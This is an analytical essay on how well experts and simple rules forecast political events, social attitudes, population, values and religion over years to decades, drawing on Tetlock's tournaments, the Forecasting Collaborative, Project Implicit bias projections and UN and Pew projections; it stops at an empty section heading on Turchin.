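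A more direct measure of this is how often forecasters gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing would get this right half the time. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), reports that the nuclear experts' figure fell only from 98% at five years to 97% at 25, while the figure for non-experts on nuclear weapons fell from 93% to 89%. On borders the figure fell from 86% to 75%, still well above guessing.

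The nuclear experts did better than non-experts both on countries that built nuclear weapons and on countries that didn't. Their average 25-year forecasts were 75% for India, 72% for North Korea and 71% for Pakistan, all of which went nuclear. Non-experts gave each of the three a little over 50%. Non-experts also gave higher chances than the experts did to Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, none of which built a bomb. The political scientist Solingen suggests that non-experts reasoned from a general theory that any threatened country that can build nuclear weapons eventually will. Experts gave Iran 52% and non-experts gave it 46%. Iran didn't build a bomb, so both forecasts were far off unless the true chance was close to even.

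Expertise helped with forecasts about nuclear weapons but not border changes. Poast argues in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that this is because building a bomb is so technical that a well-informed newspaper reader can misjudge how hard it is, whereas border disputes are common and easier to follow. Tetlock and colleagues add that few people could be experts on secession in Sri Lanka, Nigeria, Canada and Spain at once. Both explanations came after the results, so they are hypotheses that still need testing.

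### Extending the curve

Tetlock and colleagues then asked what would happen at longer lead times. They fitted a curve to the average scores at 5, 10 and 25 years and extended it to 100:

Brier score at lead time t = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ α)^(−β))

The score starts at zero, on the assumption that forecasters know the present state of the world, and rises with lead time. The constant α is the lead time at which the score reaches 0.5, and β sets how steeply it rises. On the fitted curves, the border forecasts reach 0.25, the coin-tosser's score, just after 50 years. The nuclear experts would still score well below 0.25 after 100 years.

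The curve can't support the claim that political forecasting works for about 50 years, because it has two adjustable constants and data at only three lead times. The same kind of curve reaches 0.25 at about 50 years if drawn exactly through the published border scores for 10 and 25 years, and at about 68 years if drawn through those for 5 and 25 years. Both estimates lie beyond the last observation.

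The shape of the curve is odd too. It keeps rising towards 1, the score for being certain and wrong every time, even though a forecaster who knows nothing about the distant future can score 0.25 by always saying 50%. The coin toss is also a weak baseline. At 25 years the border forecasts were still 40% better than a coin toss, but their skill against the base rate had fallen to 12%. Measured against the base rate, their horizon would probably be shorter than the graph shows.

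The scores depend on only a few historical events. All the nuclear successes come from three countries, and Pakistan and North Korea each count twice at 25 years because Tetlock asked about them in both rounds. Seven of the nine border changes involve Ethiopia, Russia or Serbia. When Tetlock and colleagues tested whether the nuclear experts' lead could be chance, they treated every combination of country, year and lead time as a separate case, 126 in all. This makes the result look more certain than evidence from three countries can justify, because one event can affect several cases. North Korea's single nuclear test in 2006, for example, affects three.

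### What sceptics and moderate optimists each have right

Tetlock and colleagues present their study as a contest between two schools. Radical sceptics think long-range political forecasting is futile. Moderate optimists, whom they call meliorists, expect some subjects to be predictable for decades and others not. Tetlock and colleagues lean towards the optimists but give the sceptics good arguments.

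One limitation is that the researchers chose the questions. They looked for things that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and most of the answers were zero. Forecasters needed little insight, for example, to give Sweden no chance of building a nuclear bomb. The researchers concede this, but answer that the nuclear experts still led on the hard cases alone, whether those were the three countries that went nuclear or those three plus Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. That shows the lead did not come only from easy questions. It does not show how experts would do on a fair sample of everything that matters in politics, which nobody knows how to draw.

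Sceptics can also point out that history ran only once. The 1997 group estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear experts said 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while the others said 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. If someone had used one before 2007, the same forecasts would have given the experts a worse average score on those two questions, 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. We can't tell from the record whether the experts judged the risk correctly or were lucky.

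Tetlock and colleagues also rescored the forecasts against other imagined histories. When they counted Iran as a nuclear power, the experts' lead grew slightly, because the experts had been more worried about Iran. When they added Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya, everyone's scores got much worse and the lead shrank but remained. The finding therefore holds under some alternative histories, but not under one with a nuclear war.

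Nassim Taleb, a former trader known for writing about extreme events, attacks the whole tournament programme, which he thinks is falsely presented as a way to measure the risk of catastrophe. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that it was never meant to do that. The reply is fair, but it concedes an important limitation. A yes-or-no question about war treats a war that kills ten thousand people the same as one that kills ten million, and someone planning for the next 25 years cares mostly about that difference.

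The optimists' best argument is that one good counterexample refutes the sceptics' claim that nobody can forecast politics beyond five years. Experts working quickly on a crude scale picked out India, Pakistan and North Korea as likely nuclear powers, and they had reasons for doing so. One wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues chose this forecaster's explanation because it came true, but they say the pattern of forecasts suggests that most of the nuclear experts reasoned similarly.

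I don't think a sceptic can dismiss that as a fluke without explaining why the experts were right about the particular countries.

 Borders are a different matter. Expertise added nothing there at any lead time, which is what sceptics would expect.

To settle the argument, Tetlock and colleagues want each side to commit to a prediction before the next study. They suggest that sceptics might predict an expert advantage of zero beyond five years, give or take 0.1 on a standard scale of effect size, and that optimists might predict 0.2, give or take 0.15. The nuclear experts' advantage was 0.4, which differs from the sceptics' prediction by four times their margin and from the optimists' by 1.3 times theirs. But Tetlock and colleagues made up both predictions, and no actual sceptic has agreed to either.

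Poast doubts that yes-or-no forecasts are the right thing to test, because good theories make conditional claims. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to instability, on the assumption that NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead, so the forecast was never tested, and Poast is too generous in concluding that it was quite accurate.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

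In a newer tournament, held from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers paid for good arguments as well as accuracy. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion still barely changed either group's forecasts. The experts remained more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI.

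By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But the individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that kept moving as before, which simple rules predict well.

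Taking the median of the participants' forecasts made them much more accurate, as averaging had done for Tetlock's hedgehogs. The participants were a large, carefully chosen group, but on these questions, at lead times of up to three years, their medians did not beat a straight-line trend. There is weak evidence that the medians beat a forecast of "no change".

Superforecasters and experts made their biggest errors on the speed of technology, underestimating progress in AI and overestimating it in climate technology. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air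 in 2024, while the median expert had forecast 0.60 million and the median superforecaster 0.32 million.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most over the previous 18 months, and AI experts somewhat less. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026. However, most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by then.

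Todd's errors show that "the trend continues" is not always a single rule. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so many of the forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. Anyone who extends a trend has to choose where it starts, which is easy only in hindsight.

The organisers had also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-run risk to trust, but so far it hasn't. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. This is weak evidence of no connection, since 38 questions over three years can't separate good forecasters from lucky ones very well. Still, nobody can yet point to a track record that supports their view of long-run risk. *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting*, a sceptical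 essay on the tournament, compares its long-range forecasts to opinion polls, which measure what people believe rather than what will happen.

In Tetlock's 1997 group, the nuclear experts, who had the better record, saw less risk of nuclear war than the others over 10 and 25 years. The two groups' estimates were almost the same over 50 years (29% and 30%) and 100 years (40% and 42%). Even someone who trusted the experts completely would learn almost nothing more from them than from the others about the risk by 2097.

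## Can social scientists predict how attitudes will move?

The experts in Tetlock's studies mostly predicted events, such as a nuclear test or a secession. Psychologists and sociologists more often study things that shift a little every month, such as prejudice, happiness and support for political parties. They have theories about what causes these shifts, so it seems reasonable to ask them to predict future ones.

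### The Forecasting Collaborative

In April 2020 Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, began recruiting teams of researchers to forecast American moods and attitudes over a year. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports the results.

Teams could choose among 12 monthly series. Three estimated life satisfaction, positive emotion and negative emotion from Twitter posts. Two tracked support for Democrats and Republicans in opinion polls, and one tracked polarization, measured as the gap in presidential approval between the two parties' supporters. The other six used data from volunteers on the Project Implicit website to track explicit and implicit bias about Asian Americans, African Americans, and women and careers. Explicit bias is what people report when asked directly, while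 implicit bias is measured by a test of how fast they sort words and pictures. For example, someone who sorts faster when "white" and "good" share a key than when "Black" and "good" share one is scored as biased towards white people.

Each team received 39 months of past figures and forecast every month from May 2020 to April 2021. In this first tournament, 86 teams submitted 359 forecasts, each covering one series for twelve months. Six months later, the organisers gave the teams feedback on their forecasts and newer figures, let them revise, and admitted 34 new teams. In the November tournament, 120 teams submitted 546 forecasts, which were scored over the remaining six months. For comparison, 802 members of the American public saw the same data as the May teams and submitted forecasts on the same kind of form.

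The organisers also scored three simple rules: the average of the past figures, a random walk (past monthly changes, drawn at random and added on), and a straight line through some stretch of the past. In the May tournament the scientists beat all three rules on one series out of 12. In November they beat all three on five. The published error ratios convert into approximate skill against whichever rule was hardest to beat:

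| Tournament | Series on which scientists beat all three rules | Skill against the hardest rule |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Gender and careers, explicit | 35% |
| November 2020 | African Americans, explicit | 55% |
| November 2020 | Gender and careers, implicit | 37% |
| November 2020 | Asian Americans, explicit | 28% |
| November 2020 | African Americans, implicit | 26% |
| November 2020 | Asian Americans, implicit | 26% |

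All of these successes were on Project Implicit series. The scientists never beat all three rules on well-being or party politics, and in November their error on polarization was about twice that of the straight line. Even the five best forecasts for each series were less accurate than a straight line roughly half the time.

The rules were probably also easier to beat than they sound, because the organisers drew the stretches of past data and the monthly changes at random, to imitate someone using the data without any insight. Repeating the latest figure might have been harder to beat than a random walk.

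Overall, the scientists' forecasts were not significantly more accurate than the public's. The scientists did better on four series (life satisfaction, polarization and the two on gender and careers), but the evidence was strong only for life satisfaction. Comparing individual errors could miss an advantage the scientists had as a group, if their mistakes cancelled out as the hedgehogs' did. But the Collaborative also drew a curve through each group's forecasts, and the scientists' and the public's curves overlapped on half of the 12 series.

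### What the better teams did

Just over half of the May forecasts came from statistical modelling and 42% from theory or intuition alone, with the rest mixing the two. Forecasts that used past data were more accurate in both tournaments. In May, those based on theory or intuition alone were no more accurate than the public's.

Simple statistical methods did better than complicated ones, and teams that took the course of the pandemic into account were not measurably more accurate. Teams did better if a member had published research on the topic or had entered a forecasting tournament before, but their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

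All these differences are small. After the Collaborative adjusted for some series being harder to forecast than others, everything it recorded about the teams and their methods explained only about 4% of the variation in accuracy. Only one of May's winning teams won again in November. Teams that revised their forecasts after six months of feedback did no better than teams that had just joined.

### How good are the excuses?

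Grossmann's teams were forecasting the first year of a pandemic, a hard period to predict. The MASE scales their errors by the monthly changes in the calmer period before 2020. It averaged 3.16 for the first six months of the May forecasts and 2.59 for the last six. Errors normally grow with lead time, but here several series jumped early in the pandemic and then drifted back.

The pandemic therefore excuses large errors, but not a tie with the public, who lived through the same year with the same data, or with simple rules that used no information about viruses. The organisers had picked these series partly because researchers already had theories about how disease and isolation affect them. By November everyone knew about the pandemic, and the scientists still failed to beat all three rules on seven series. They might do better in calmer times, as the Collaborative allows, but the simple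 rules would too.

New information made the forecasts more accurate. When the same teams forecast the same months, their November forecasts had 22% less error than their May forecasts. The Collaborative attributes the improvement to the extra pandemic data rather than the shorter lead time, but the two are hard to separate because a shorter lead time helps largely by letting forecasters use newer data.

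A second objection is that 39 months of noisy figures is too little data to learn much from. This is a fair defense of complicated models, which need long records. Noise also increases everyone's error, which makes it harder to distinguish informed forecasters from ignorant ones. But noise can't explain why some series were harder to forecast than others. Support for the parties, measured by representative polls, was among the hardest to forecast, while some of the bias scores, which came from self-selected volunteers, were among the easiest. Teams could also use other data.

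Twelve months may be too short for theory to help. Theories about education or generational replacement predict slow change, which monthly fluctuations can easily hide over a year. Tetlock's nuclear experts showed considerable skill at ten years despite having no measurable skill at five. These are good reasons not to apply the tournament results to longer lead times, but they don't justify thinking that social scientists do better at them. And a theory about how isolation affects people's moods should be of some use even within a single year of lockdowns.

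### Quick judgments about the pandemic

Many psychologists made public predictions in 2020 without building a model. *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists' accuracy in predicting societal change* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2023) describes a companion project in which Cendri Hutcherson, Grossmann and colleagues studied these judgments. They found 719 judgments by 213 scientists in news articles about the pandemic, often on subjects outside the scientist's own field.

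In April 2020 the researchers also asked 401 psychological scientists from 39 countries how much American society would change in six months, one year and two years. They asked about 11 subjects, including trust, depression and polarization, and could reliably score the predictions for seven. Later that year they asked another 316 scientists and 394 members of the American public about the same 11 subjects and four more, and could score the predictions for ten of the 15.

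The scientists were no more accurate than the public. Neither specific expertise nor experience made a significant difference, whereas in the tournaments having published on the topic had helped a little. The scientists were, sensibly, less sure of their answers than the public. However, in the University of Waterloo's *Q&A* (2023), Grossmann recalls a less cautious researcher telling a major conference that their theory had "predicted everything in the pandemic".

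### When will prejudice reach zero?

Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji, then both at Harvard, used the Project Implicit data to look much further ahead. Their first study, *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes* (2019), used 4.4 million tests. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Implicit Attitudes Can Change Over the Long Term*, implicit bias against gay people fell by 33% in a decade and explicit bias by 49%. Charlesworth and Banaji report in an essay on the same data that implicit race bias fell by 17%.

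They forecast with a family of models called ARIMA, which economists also use. A stripped-down version looks like this:

next month's bias = this month's bias + drift + shock

The drift is a constant slope, and the shocks are random and average zero. The full models add a yearly cycle and let the effect of a shock linger. In the simplified version, the central forecast for *h* months ahead is the current bias plus *h* times the drift. This gives a straight line, and the projected date of neutrality is where it reaches zero. The interval around the line gives a range of dates, and the interval widens with lead time because the shocks add up.

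The essay forecast that implicit attitudes to sexuality would reach neutrality between 2025 and 2045. In January 2022 the Harvard Gazette (2022) reported Charlesworth as saying that attitudes on sexual orientation were already very close to neutral, while implicit bias against disabled people would probably take more than 200 years to reach neutrality. Implicit attitudes to race were changing more slowly than those to sexuality. The model built on data up to 2020 forecast that implicit race bias would fall from 0.23 to 0.21 by the end of 2024, on a scale where zero means no bias. At that rate it would reach zero in the 2060s or 2070s. Explicit attitudes to race were already neutral in 2020.

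These models' forecasts were based on earlier years, and data from 2016 to 2020 had followed them, apart from a rise in some implicit biases around 2016 that lasted about a year. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Attitudes Improve for Sex and Race. Disability and Age?*, Charlesworth compares attitudes to a river that wears away a boulder and goes on flowing as before.

### What happened after 2020

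The trends then stopped. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026) compares the old forecasts with results from 2.5 million Americans tested from 2021 to 2024. Positive numbers in the table mean a preference for straight or white people. The explicit scale runs from −3 to +3, so its numbers are not comparable with the implicit ones.

| Bias | Start of 2021 | Forecast for end of 2024 | Observed at end of 2024 |
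|---|---|---|---|
| Sexuality, implicit | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Sexuality, explicit | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.08 |
| Race, implicit | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Race, explicit | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.01 |

In all four rows, a prediction of no change from the start of 2021 would have been closer to the outcome than the model's forecast.

The forecasts clearly failed, but the reversal is smaller than the percentages suggest. Charlesworth and colleagues report that explicit anti-gay bias rose by 10%, which is about 0.01 points on a scale six points wide. They also report a 79% rise in explicit race bias, but the average respondent moved closer to neutrality, from a very slight preference for Black people to almost none. The forecast was for movement in the opposite direction.

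The averages also combine opposite trends. Conservatives' explicit anti-gay bias rose substantially in four years, from 0.82 to 1.11, while liberals moved slightly further towards preferring gay people.

The trend reversed fastest among young people, whose implicit race bias rose from 0.23 in 2021 to 0.26 by the end of 2024, while older people's fell from 0.28 to 0.27. This undermines another reasonable forecast. In the 2019 study, the decline in implicit race bias had come mostly from Millennials, and Pacific Standard's *Americans Are Becoming Less Racist and Homophobic, According to New Research* took this to mean that bias would gradually fall as older generations died, which requires young people to stay less biased than older people.

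*Have Young Americans Turned Against Gay Rights?* (Cox, Grace and Shields, 2026) questions whether opinion polls show that young Americans have turned against gay people. Gallup found that moral acceptance of same-sex relationships fell only after 2022. The share of Americans who think the country needs to do more for gay equality fell from half in 2020 to 39% in 2025, but Cox and colleagues think many people had concluded that gay Americans now had plenty of influence, which is different from disliking them.

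Other polling fits the age pattern better. PRRI's *Mapping Support for LGBTQ Rights Across the 50 States* (2026) found that support for laws against discrimination fell from 80% to 70% among people aged 18–29 between 2015 and 2025, largely because of young Republicans. Among people aged 65 and over, it rose from 61% to 74%.

The surveys use different questions, and Project Implicit's volunteers are disproportionately female, educated and liberal. Charlesworth and colleagues reweighted the sample to keep its make-up constant over time. This guards against mistaking a change in who volunteers for a change in attitudes, but it does not make the sample representative of the country. There is therefore stronger evidence that the steady decline in bias has stopped than that hostility has grown much.

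Charlesworth and colleagues date the turn in most implicit biases to mid-2020, just before the data behind the forecasts ended. Nobody has a well-tested explanation for the turn. The team found that anti-gay bias had not risen more in states that voted more heavily for Trump in 2020. They suggest a combination of the pandemic, economic worries and political conflict, but acknowledge that they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results.

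### How wide should the range have been?

The models' intervals did much better than their central lines. Across the 12 series with forecasts (six kinds of bias, each measured both ways), an average of 82% of monthly values fell inside the 80% intervals and about 98% inside the 95% intervals. This is good calibration, but less impressive than it looks, because neighbouring months resemble each other and the early months are easy to forecast. A reader who looked at the whole interval in 2020, rather than only the central line or a date in a newspaper, would have known that a stall was quite possible.

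Charlesworth and colleagues have since made new projections from January 2025. These are the 95% intervals, converted into calendar years:

| Bias | Optimistic end | Central forecast | Pessimistic end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexuality, implicit | neutral in 2029 | neutral in 2039 | neutral in 2076 |
| Sexuality, explicit | already neutral | over 200 years to neutral | doubles by 2051 |
| Race, implicit | neutral in 2060 | over 200 years to neutral | doubles by 2089 |
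| Race, explicit | already neutral | already neutral | neutral in 2054 |

The central date for implicit attitudes to sexuality, 2039, is still within the original window of 2025 to 2045, so that forecast may still come true. But the new interval spans nearly 48 years, compared with 20 for the original window. For implicit race bias, the interval leaves open whether bias will rise or fall.

Dates like these are fragile because they come from dividing a level by a slope. Implicit bias on sexuality stands at 0.12, and a fall of 0.008 a year would remove it in 15 years. At half that rate it would take 30 years, and with no slope the bias would never disappear. The software that fits the models also determines whether they include a constant slope. The model for implicit attitudes to sexuality includes one and the model for implicit attitudes to race does not, which is largely why the central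 date for sexuality is 2039 and the date for race is more than two centuries away.

SPSP, a society of social psychologists, published an estimate that the implicit association of men with careers and women with family will take at least 134 years to disappear, but Project Implicit's usable records begin only in 2007. Standard ARIMA forecast intervals account for random shocks but usually not for error in the slope or the choice of model, so even a range of 48 years is probably too narrow.

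## What can be forecast decades ahead?

The projections of implicit bias extended a trend that was not certain to continue. Population forecasters have more information to work with, because everyone who will be 40 in 2046 is already about 20. The same is true to a lesser degree of forecasts of values and religion, because most people who will be adults in 20 years are adults now.

### People who are already born

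Demographers usually project a population with a method called cohort component projection. As a group of them explain in The Society Pages (2025), it starts from a count of people by age. The demographer applies birth, death and migration rates to each age group to get next year's population, then repeats the step for every later year. The total obeys an accounting identity:

population next year = population this year + births − deaths + net migration

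The identity is always true, so any forecast error comes from the starting count or the rates. Errors in some rates matter far more than errors in others. Suppose 100,000 people are 20 today, and a demographer expects 2% of them to die before 40. If 3% die instead, the forecast of 40-year-olds is about 1% too high. But if the demographer overestimates the birth rate by a third, the forecast of newborns is a third too high.

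The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) compares past United Nations population projections with later estimates. In 15-year projections for the major world regions, the numbers of people aged 15 to 64 were within 2% of the later estimates. The accurate age range began at 20 in 20-year projections and at 25 in 25-year projections, so it included only people who were already alive when demographers made the projections. For Europe and North America, 15-year projections had 12% too many children under five. They also had 12% too few people over 80, because death rates fell faster than demographers expected.

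The UN's projections of total world population look very accurate. In 1958 it projected 6.28 billion people for 2000, and in 1998 it estimated 6.06 billion, so the earlier figure was less than 4% too high. The worst projection in the series, from 1968, was 7% too high, but its figure for 1980 was 4.46 billion, close to the actual 4.44 billion, according to Our World in Data.

A 1980 forecast from the collection that Muehlhauser found so hard to learn from had world population growing from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000, which was about 5% too high. A forecast of "no change" would have missed by nearly 2 billion, so the 1980 forecast had a skill of about 85% against that baseline. But a straight line through the populations of 1970 (about 3.7 billion) and 1975 reaches roughly 6 billion in 2000, and compared with that line the forecast had little or no skill. The cohort method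 that demographers use is more valuable for forecasting the number of people at each age, which can't be done by extending a line through the totals.

Some errors in country projections also cancel out in the world total. For individual countries, the National Research Council found an average error of just under 5% at five years and 17% at 30. The average error in 20-year projections was 4% for countries with at least 100 million people and 19% for those with under a million. In the Middle East and North Africa, 25-year projections were off by almost a quarter, partly because of unexpected migration. Some of the error came from the starting population, which demographers often get wrong. By 1996 the UN had revised its estimate of the 1950 world population 17 times.

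A population's age structure can keep it growing long after people start having small families. The large generations born earlier are still alive, and few of their members have reached the ages when most people die. Demographers call this population momentum. South Korea's population grew until 2020 despite decades of low fertility and little migration, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Updated Population Estimates and Projections for 34 Countries* (2024). The bureau doesn't expect the population to fall below its 1990 level until 2055. Momentum can also shrink a population, because a small generation of women will have few children in total even if each has more than her mother did.

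### Births are another matter

American demographers failed to recognize the baby boom even after it had started. Whelpton, Eldridge and Siegel (1947), in *Forecasts of the Population of the United States 1945-1975*, noted that by April 1945 the country had over a million more children under five than the highest forecast from 1942. They still thought their long-run assumptions needed only minor changes. Their medium projection has the population peaking at 164.6 million in 1990 and falling to 163.3 million by 2000.

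The 2000 census counted 281 million people. The medium projection was too low partly because it assumed no immigration. But it was already 43 million too low by 1970, before immigration returned on a large scale. Even the highest projection for 1970 was only 177 million, which the country reached in 1959.

Whelpton and colleagues had reasons for caution. American fertility had been falling for more than a century, and the wartime rise in births could easily have been temporary. A temporary rise looks the same as a new trend in its first few years.

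In South Korea the errors were in the opposite direction. The Asia Business Daily's *South Korea's Low Birthrate and Aging Speed, Overwhelming Among OECD Countries* compares the government's 2010-based projections for 2022 with the actual figures. The table also includes the 2010 levels, to show how accurate a forecast of no change would have been.

| Quantity | Level in 2010 | Forecast for 2022 | Actual 2022 | Skill against "no change" |
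|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children per woman | 1.23 | 1.37 | 0.78 | −31% |
| Share aged 65 and over | 11% | 17.2% | 17.4% | 97% |

The same statisticians made both forecasts in the same projection. Everyone who would be 65 in 2022 was already 53 in 2010, while the children had not yet been conceived. The small error in the elderly share may even come from the shortfall in births, because having fewer children raises the proportion of old people in a country.

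South Korean forecasters became more pessimistic about fertility shortly before it began to recover. In 2021 they expected it to reach a low of 0.70 in 2024 and then rise. Two years later they expected it to keep falling, to 0.65 in 2025, The Japan Times (2023) reported. In November 2024 the U.S. Census Bureau also dropped its assumption of a rebound, for lack of evidence, and held fertility constant at its estimate of 0.68. But fertility was already rising, and reached 0.75 in 2024 and 0.80 in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026).

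The rise has since sped up. The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September* (2026) reports that births in the first nine months of 2026 were 14.3% higher than a year earlier, the fastest growth for that period since records began in 1981. The fertility rate reached 0.9 in the third quarter. The government credits more marriages, a larger population in their thirties and more positive attitudes to having children. A demographer could have foreseen the larger population in their thirties in the 1990s, but it can't explain much of the rise in fertility, because the fertility rate already adjusts for the number of women. Marriages fell in September, though the government thinks couples were waiting for a subsidy that starts next year.

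Such errors matter more in longer-range forecasts. Our World in Data's *South Korea's population is set to shrink* (2026) reports the UN's projection that the country's population will fall from about 52 million to 22 million by 2100. The outcome depends on how many children women choose to have, and most of those women haven't been born yet.

The same uncertainty affects the world total. The United Nations' latest revision, *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), gives an 80% chance that world population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. The UN expects the peak in the mid-2080s, at about 10.3 billion. According to *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick put the peak at 2056. But the number of people over 60 in 2056 hardly depends on which date is right,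 because all of them are already over 30.

### When one generation replaces another

Opinions can also change without anyone changing their mind, because older people die and younger people with different views become adults. Sociologists call this cohort replacement. Imagine a country of 1,000 adults. Half belong to an older generation, 30% of whom support some reform, and half to a younger one, 70% of whom support it. Overall support is 50%. Each year 20 of the older adults die and 20 people with the younger generation's views come of age. The country loses 6 supporters and gains 14, so support rises by 0.8 percentage points:

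yearly change = share of adults replaced × gap between newcomers and those they replace

= 2% × 40 points = 0.8 points

After ten years support is 58%. After 25 years the older generation is gone and support stops at 70%, unless the next generation differs again. Replacement in the United States is nearer 1.5% a year, so the change is even slower. A forecaster can calculate all this from a single survey, provided that people keep the views they formed when young and newcomers resemble today's young adults.

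The political scientist Ronald Inglehart made a forecast of this kind in 1971. He divided people by which goals they thought most important for their country. "Materialists" chose order and stable prices, and "post-materialists" chose free speech and more say in government. He theorized that people who grow up in security take it for granted and go on to care more about self-expression. *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* describes the 1970 surveys of six West European countries behind the forecast. Materialists outnumbered post-materialists by twelve to one among people aged 65 and over, but post-materialists were slightly ahead among those born after the Second World War.

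If those differences lasted, western Europe would become steadily more post-materialist as the older generations died. After 35 years of surveys, Inglehart concluded that the predicted change had happened. Answers also shift with inflation, because stable prices are among the goals on the list. But even after adjustment for inflation and unemployment, post-materialism rose over the two decades to the early 1990s in all eight West European countries with data.

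Inglehart forecast the direction correctly, but generational replacement may not be the whole reason. *Postmaterialist Values and Adult Political Learning* (2012) finds that people within the same generation also moved steadily towards post-materialism as Europe grew richer. Inglehart had expected such movements to be small and temporary. If adults were changing, part of Inglehart's success came from decades of rising prosperity, which no one could have foreseen from the 1970 surveys. Inglehart was also forecasting a direction, which is easier to forecast than a number.

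*Exploring the Unknown*, written before the World Values Survey of 2005–06, predicted where each country likely to take part would fall on two scales of cultural values. The same model had been "surprisingly accurate" when tried on 80 societies surveyed around 2000. That accuracy is impressive for countries that had never been surveyed, but for the others the model needed to predict better than assuming that their scores had not changed since the last survey.

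### Same-sex marriage

Generational replacement would have been a poor guide to American opinion on same-sex marriage. In 1996 Gallup found that 27% of Americans thought such marriages should be legally valid, including 41% of those under 30 and 14% of those aged 65 and over. A forecaster who assumed that nobody would change their mind could have multiplied that 27-point age gap by a replacement rate of 1.5% a year. Over 18 years that adds about 7 points, for a forecast of 34% in 2014. The actual figure was 55%, so the forecast would have predicted only a quarter of the rise.

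Most of the rest came from people changing their minds. Americans aged 65 and over in 2014 had been at least 47 in 1996, when about 15% of people that age were in favour. By 2014, 42% of this group were. Deaths among opponents can't account for a near tripling. In a 2013 poll by the Pew Research Center, 28% of supporters said they had once thought otherwise.

Young adults had changed as well. By 2014, 78% of Americans under 30 supported same-sex marriage, almost twice the share among young people in 1996. Both assumptions behind the simple forecast had therefore failed, and both failures made it underestimate support. The assumptions can also fail in the other direction, as they did when young Americans' implicit race bias rose after 2020. By 2025 support for same-sex marriage had stopped rising, at 68%, and support among Republicans had fallen well below its peak.

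### Will religion fade?

In 1968 the sociologist Peter Berger told the *New York Times* that by the twenty-first century religious believers would survive only in small sects, holding out against a worldwide secular culture. He thought that modern life exposes people to many rival beliefs and so makes each harder to take for granted. In 1999 he withdrew the forecast, writing that most of the world was as religious as ever and that western Europe was an exception. He came to think that living among rival faiths affects the way people hold their beliefs more than it affects whether they are religious.

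Berger had assumed that the rest of the world would follow Europe, and he had left out births. Pew's researchers included births in their 2015 projections. They applied the cohort method to each religion separately, using its age structure, fertility and the rate at which people join or leave. They projected that Muslims would grow from 23% of the world's population in 2010 to 30% in 2050. The share of people with no religion would fall from 16% to 13%, even though the researchers expected many more people to leave religion than to take it up, because the non-religious are older and have fewer children.

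The part of the projection that depended on people's choices soon proved wrong. Pew expected the Christian share of the American population to fall from 78% in 2010 to 66% in 2050, but its large 2023–24 survey found that only 62% of adults were Christian. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the projection included children, but the decline seems to have happened about 25 years earlier than projected. Worldwide, the non-religious share rose by almost one percentage point between 2010 and 2020, although Pew had expected it to begin falling in that period.

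In 2022 Pew published scenarios for the Christian share of Americans, which was 64% in 2020. If nobody changes religion, the share falls to 54% by 2070 because younger people are less likely to be Christian. If people leave Christianity at an ever faster rate, it falls to 35%. So about 10 points of the decline come from differences between generations already alive, and up to 19 more depend on how many people decide to leave.

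The decline then paused, and the Christian share in Pew's surveys stayed between about 60% and 64% from 2019 to 2025. Generational replacement may still have been lowering the share, although some commentators saw a revival. In the 2023–24 survey, 46% of the youngest adults were Christian, compared with 80% of the oldest. If 1.5% of adults are replaced each year, that gap lowers the national share by about half a point a year, or 3 points in six years, which is hard to see in surveys that move by a point or two from one year to the next. If the share is still 62% in the mid-2030s, either many adults will have returned to Christianity or the next generation will be more religious than the last.

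### Turchin's turbulent twenties

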